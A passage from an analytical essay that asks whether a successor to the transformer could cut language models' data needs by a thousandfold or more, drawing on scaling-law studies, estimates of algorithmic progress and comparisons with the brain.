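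His claim about energy also doesn't settle how efficiently the brain learns. An earlier post, *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), lists energy per operation and the amount of data needed for learning as separate kinds of efficiency, and a brain could be near the limit on one and far from it on the other. For learning, he relies on a different argument that he considers softer. He thinks researchers had worked out much of the brain's basic method by the 1990s and then needed only enough computation. A developer can spend the same computation budget on a brain-sized network that learns from one lifetime of experience or on a network 100 times smaller that trains for far longer. He says GPT-4 was the second kind, and that it ended up knowing more than any person but was worse than a human expert at reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

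This would mean the brain's efficiency comes from how it divides its budget between parameters and data, and doesn't require an undiscovered architecture. But by the Chinchilla law, a brain-sized transformer trained on one lifetime of data would do about as well as GPT-2. Cannell recognises that the brain is evidence for ways of scaling that don't follow that law, but he doesn't say how a transformer would have to change to benefit from so many parameters and so little data.

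## Have new architectures reduced the need for data before?

A successor to the transformer could improve on the Chinchilla law in two ways. The law gives the part of the loss due to limited training text as *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *D* is the number of tokens. A better architecture might lower the coefficient *B*, which would cut the data needed by the same factor at every scale. Or it might raise the exponent *b*, which would make the loss fall faster as data grows, so that factor would increase with the size of the dataset.

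### How large the gain would have to be

Suppose a new architecture has a lower coefficient, *B*′, and reaches the old loss with only *D*′ tokens in a network of the same size. Then

$$\frac{B'}{D'^{\,b}} = \frac{B}{D^{\,b}} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(\frac{B}{B'}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the original exponent of 0.28, cutting data needs a thousandfold requires a coefficient about 7 times lower, and cutting them a hundred-thousandfold requires one about 25 times lower. Even halving the coefficient would cut data needs about 12-fold. With the corrected exponent of 0.37, the coefficient would have to fall further for the same savings.

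To calculate the same savings for a steeper exponent, we have to choose where the old and new curves meet. For the last column, we assume that both architectures do equally well with 10 million tokens, and that the old one has an exponent of 0.28 and trains on 15 trillion tokens.

| Saving in data | Cut in coefficient if *b* = 0.28 | Cut in coefficient if *b* = 0.37 | New exponent needed instead |
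|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 13 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 25 | 71 | 1.47 |

An exponent of 1.47 would be well above the best that theory suggests, which *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) gives as 0.5 or 1. If the curves met at 1 million tokens, 0.92 would be enough, but that is still close to the higher figure. A steeper exponent alone could plausibly explain a thousandfold gap, but hardly a 100,000-fold one.

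### Parallel curves

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of processor time to measure how error falls as data grows. They compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which also read one word at a time but process each word in several steps. They trained both on 0.1 to 40 per cent of a billion-word corpus. The exponent was 0.066 for both, to within about 1 per cent. It is much lower than Chinchilla's because it describes the whole loss, including the part that no amount of text can remove. Two very different speech recognisers also shared an exponent of about 0.30. Some designs had lower error than others on the same amount of data, but each doubling of the data cut their error by about the same proportion.

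On the language curve, an architecture that needed a thousandth as much data as its rivals would have a 36 per cent lower loss when trained on the same text. The differences that Hestness and colleagues report are far smaller. Increasing an LSTM's layers from two to four raised its loss by about 1.5 per cent, which would take about a quarter more data to offset. For networks that predicted one letter at a time, the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, as much as training on about 1.7 times the data would.

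The transformer was only a few months old at the time, and they didn't test it. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, later compared standard translation transformers with a transformer-LSTM hybrid and with a transformer built like today's language models. The data exponent barely changed, so a slightly worse architecture could catch up by training on more examples. Filtering the text or adding noise to it also made little difference, but the exponent got considerably worse when the researchers replaced human translations with machine translations.

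Image recognition researchers moved to an architecture that needs more data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that transformers did worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on 300 million. Unlike a convolutional network, a transformer has to learn that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook soon made transformers competitive on the smaller collection by training them on altered copies of the photographs and to match a convolutional network's predictions. So a better training method could supply much of what the older architecture had built in.

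The best precedent for a new architecture greatly reducing the need for data comes from chemistry. Neural force fields are networks that predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule. If the molecule rotates, the forces must rotate with it, and an equivariant network guarantees this by its structure instead of learning it from examples. In 2022 Simon Batzner, Boris Kozinsky and colleagues reported that their equivariant network, NequIP, outperformed existing models while using up to a thousand times less training data. A 2026 study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, cited in *Coupled Scaling* (2026), found that building in the right symmetry changes the data exponent, which determines how fast error falls as training data increases.

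An architecture can therefore cut the data needed a thousandfold, partly by making error fall faster as data is added. But NequIP has a built-in symmetry known exactly from physics, and nobody knows of a comparably exact rule for language or driving.

### What the transformer saved

Most studies of progress in language models measure savings in computation rather than data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer improved faster with added computation, so its advantage grew with scale. The researchers extrapolated to the amount of computation typically used for training in 2023 and estimated that switching from LSTMs to early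 transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352.

They also undid four later changes to the transformer, including how it encodes word order and how it keeps signals within a steady range. The resulting "retro" transformer was less efficient, but its curve had nearly the same slope as the modern one's. In these experiments, improvements made since the original transformer lowered the coefficient but barely changed the exponent.

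The comparison with the LSTM is less certain. Gundlach and colleagues found little published guidance on tuning LSTMs at different sizes, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the conclusion for depending on "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude of computation. The disadvantage may also be limited to the old LSTM rather than shared by all networks that read one word at a time. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM reached a lower loss than transformers with the same amount of computation.

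A steeper curve for computation doesn't imply a steeper one for data. For compute-optimal models, the loss above its minimum falls with computation *C* as

$$L - E \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

where *a* is the exponent for network size. With the original Chinchilla exponents, *ab*/(*a* + *b*) is 0.154. If an architecture raised *a* from 0.34 to 0.5 and left *b* alone, this would rise to 0.18. The architecture would look better and better as budgets grew, although it had only learned to make better use of its parameters. Even if the 352-fold saving came equally from smaller networks and less text, the saving in text would be only about 19-fold.

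*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) offers an explanation for why the exponents are so hard to change. A language model's last step, softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. As the model's predictions get sharper, softmax makes the gradients shrink. Liu and Gore calculate that this makes the loss fall as the inverse cube root of training time, whatever the details of the text. In a single pass through the data, more training time means more text, so the data exponent should also be about one third. This lies between the two Chinchilla estimates of 0.28 and 0.37.

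If they are right, changes inside the transformer can lower the coefficient but won't change the exponent, unless somebody replaces something as basic as softmax. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more verification. Their paper also suggests that ordinary scaling curves partly measure how many training steps a network takes, rather than how many different words it needs. Repeated text could supply some of those steps, but in the experiments with a child-sized amount of text, the benefits of repetition soon levelled off.

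### Dividing up the progress

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a version of the Chinchilla law to existing results from 231 models from 2012 to 2023, allowing both parameters and data to become more effective each year. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which would add up to a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. They estimate that the transformer contributed a factor of about 7, though anything from 3 to 46 would fit their data.

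Ho and colleagues then estimated each cause's contribution by averaging over every order in which the causes could be added. Of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3, larger networks and more text accounted for 93 per cent, more efficient use of data for 6 per cent, and more efficient use of parameters for 1 per cent. When the comparison starts from a 2012 recurrent network, the share from data efficiency rises to 17 per cent. These gains in data efficiency could come from better designs or from better text, and the researchers warn that their method can't distinguish the two.

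Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better model recipes from that of better training text. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. With a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the computation needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

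| Change | Computation saved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All pretraining progress, 2014–2023 | 22,000 | Ho and colleagues |
| Transformer instead of earlier designs | 7 | Ho and colleagues |
| Early transformer instead of LSTM, at 2023 scale | 352 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Better balance of network size and data, at 2023 scale | 3.7 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Other changes to models and training, at 2023 scale | 2.6 | Gundlach and colleagues |
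| Better model recipes, 2019–2025 | 3.7 | Patel and Han |
| Better text, 2019–2025 | 12 | Patel and Han |

The savings overlap, so we can't multiply them. Patel and Han's two separate gains would multiply to 44-fold, but changing both text and recipe gave a 1.57-fold saving per year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same on a smaller scale, where improvements that would multiply to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold together.

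The studies' estimates of how much computation the transformer saved differ by a factor of 50, mainly because Gundlach and colleagues let its advantage grow with scale. But in both sets of experiments, changes to recipes since the transformer reduced computation by less than a factor of ten. Patel and Han add that these changes mainly made enormous training runs possible, for instance by keeping the gradients from exploding, and that small experiments can't show this benefit. They also expect clean text to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for messy text.

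*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles, all between six and eight months. It points out that two are about the efficiency of training a model and the third is about the efficiency of running one. None of them measures how much less text a model needs, which is another reason to interpret published rates of progress carefully.

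### Catching up in four months

Patel also infers that data drives progress because open models lag only a short time behind closed ones. Rivals can copy data by querying a public model, but they can't copy its architecture that way. His experiment with Han is better evidence, because the lag would look the same if architecture were responsible for the progress.

If a closed laboratory found an architecture that learned from a thousandth of the usual data, it would sell access to the resulting model, and rivals could train ordinary transformers on that model's answers. They would soon have most of its skills without knowing how it had acquired them. This copying, known as distillation, takes relatively little computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of its training computation. If rivals catch up in the way Patel himself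 describes, a short lag is therefore weak evidence about what put the leader ahead.

Architectures can also spread quickly without distillation, because researchers publish papers. Epoch AI notes that other laboratories will catch up soon after a breakthrough if they can easily reproduce it. Google published the transformer in 2017, and every major developer now uses it. A long lag would have suggested that the leader had something others could neither copy nor rediscover.

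Epoch AI has a better argument for the importance of data: models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which is hard to explain by architectures whose advantage increases with scale. Forethought also thinks that better data may account for a large part of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. If so, architectures improved even less over the past decade than the steep trend in algorithmic progress suggests.

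### Would anyone have noticed a data-saving design?

This record of small gains would be stronger evidence against undiscovered architectures if researchers had been looking for ones that save data, but the leading laboratories mostly weren't. Text was plentiful and chips were expensive, so they chose designs that performed best for a given amount of computation. They also preferred smaller models, which cost less to run, so they would have had little commercial reason to use a design that needed a thousandth of the text but a much larger network.

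A design can also perform better than its rivals with little data and worse with a lot, as convolutional networks did against vision transformers. A laboratory that tested such a design only on trillions of tokens would reject it, rightly for its own purposes. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm might do worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones, which few people can afford to run.

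But many other researchers have had good reasons to use less data. Most of the world's languages have little written text. Hospitals have few labelled scans of rare diseases, and robots that practise in the real world learn slowly and wear out. Chemists need long quantum-mechanical calculations to produce their training data, so it was useful that NequIP needed less of it. Psychologists and computer scientists have also studied learning from a handful of examples for its own sake. In 2015, Brenden Lake and colleagues presented a program that used built-in assumptions about pen strokes to learn a new handwritten character from a single example about as well as people do.

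If a simple change to the transformer could cut the amount of text it needs a thousandfold, the BabyLM entrants would probably have found it by now, but their changes to architecture have cut it at most about tenfold. This is some evidence against such a change, because small tests should often be enough to reveal one. If error falls with more data along parallel curves for different architectures, as Hestness and colleagues found, a design with a much lower curve will already be ahead on a small dataset. Forethought argues that a good learning procedure also tends to carry over to new domains, as the transformer did from text to images and sound.

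Researchers could have missed a design that needs little data but an enormous amount of computation, because hardly anyone has looked for one. Academics and BabyLM entrants work with little data and modest computation, while the large laboratories have had huge amounts of computation and plenty of text. The brain learns from little data with a lot of computation, if the middle estimates of its computation are right. Even the recent experiments that used a lot of computation on 100 million tokens kept the transformer and mostly varied the settings and the number of networks.

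Developers have more reason to seek architectures that need less data as they run short of good text and spend billions of dollars a year on expert examples. Sutskever describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His own company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview but revealed little about its work. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors, aims to train capable models on far less data. Its funding shows that investors consider the problem worth working on but is not evidence that a solution exists.
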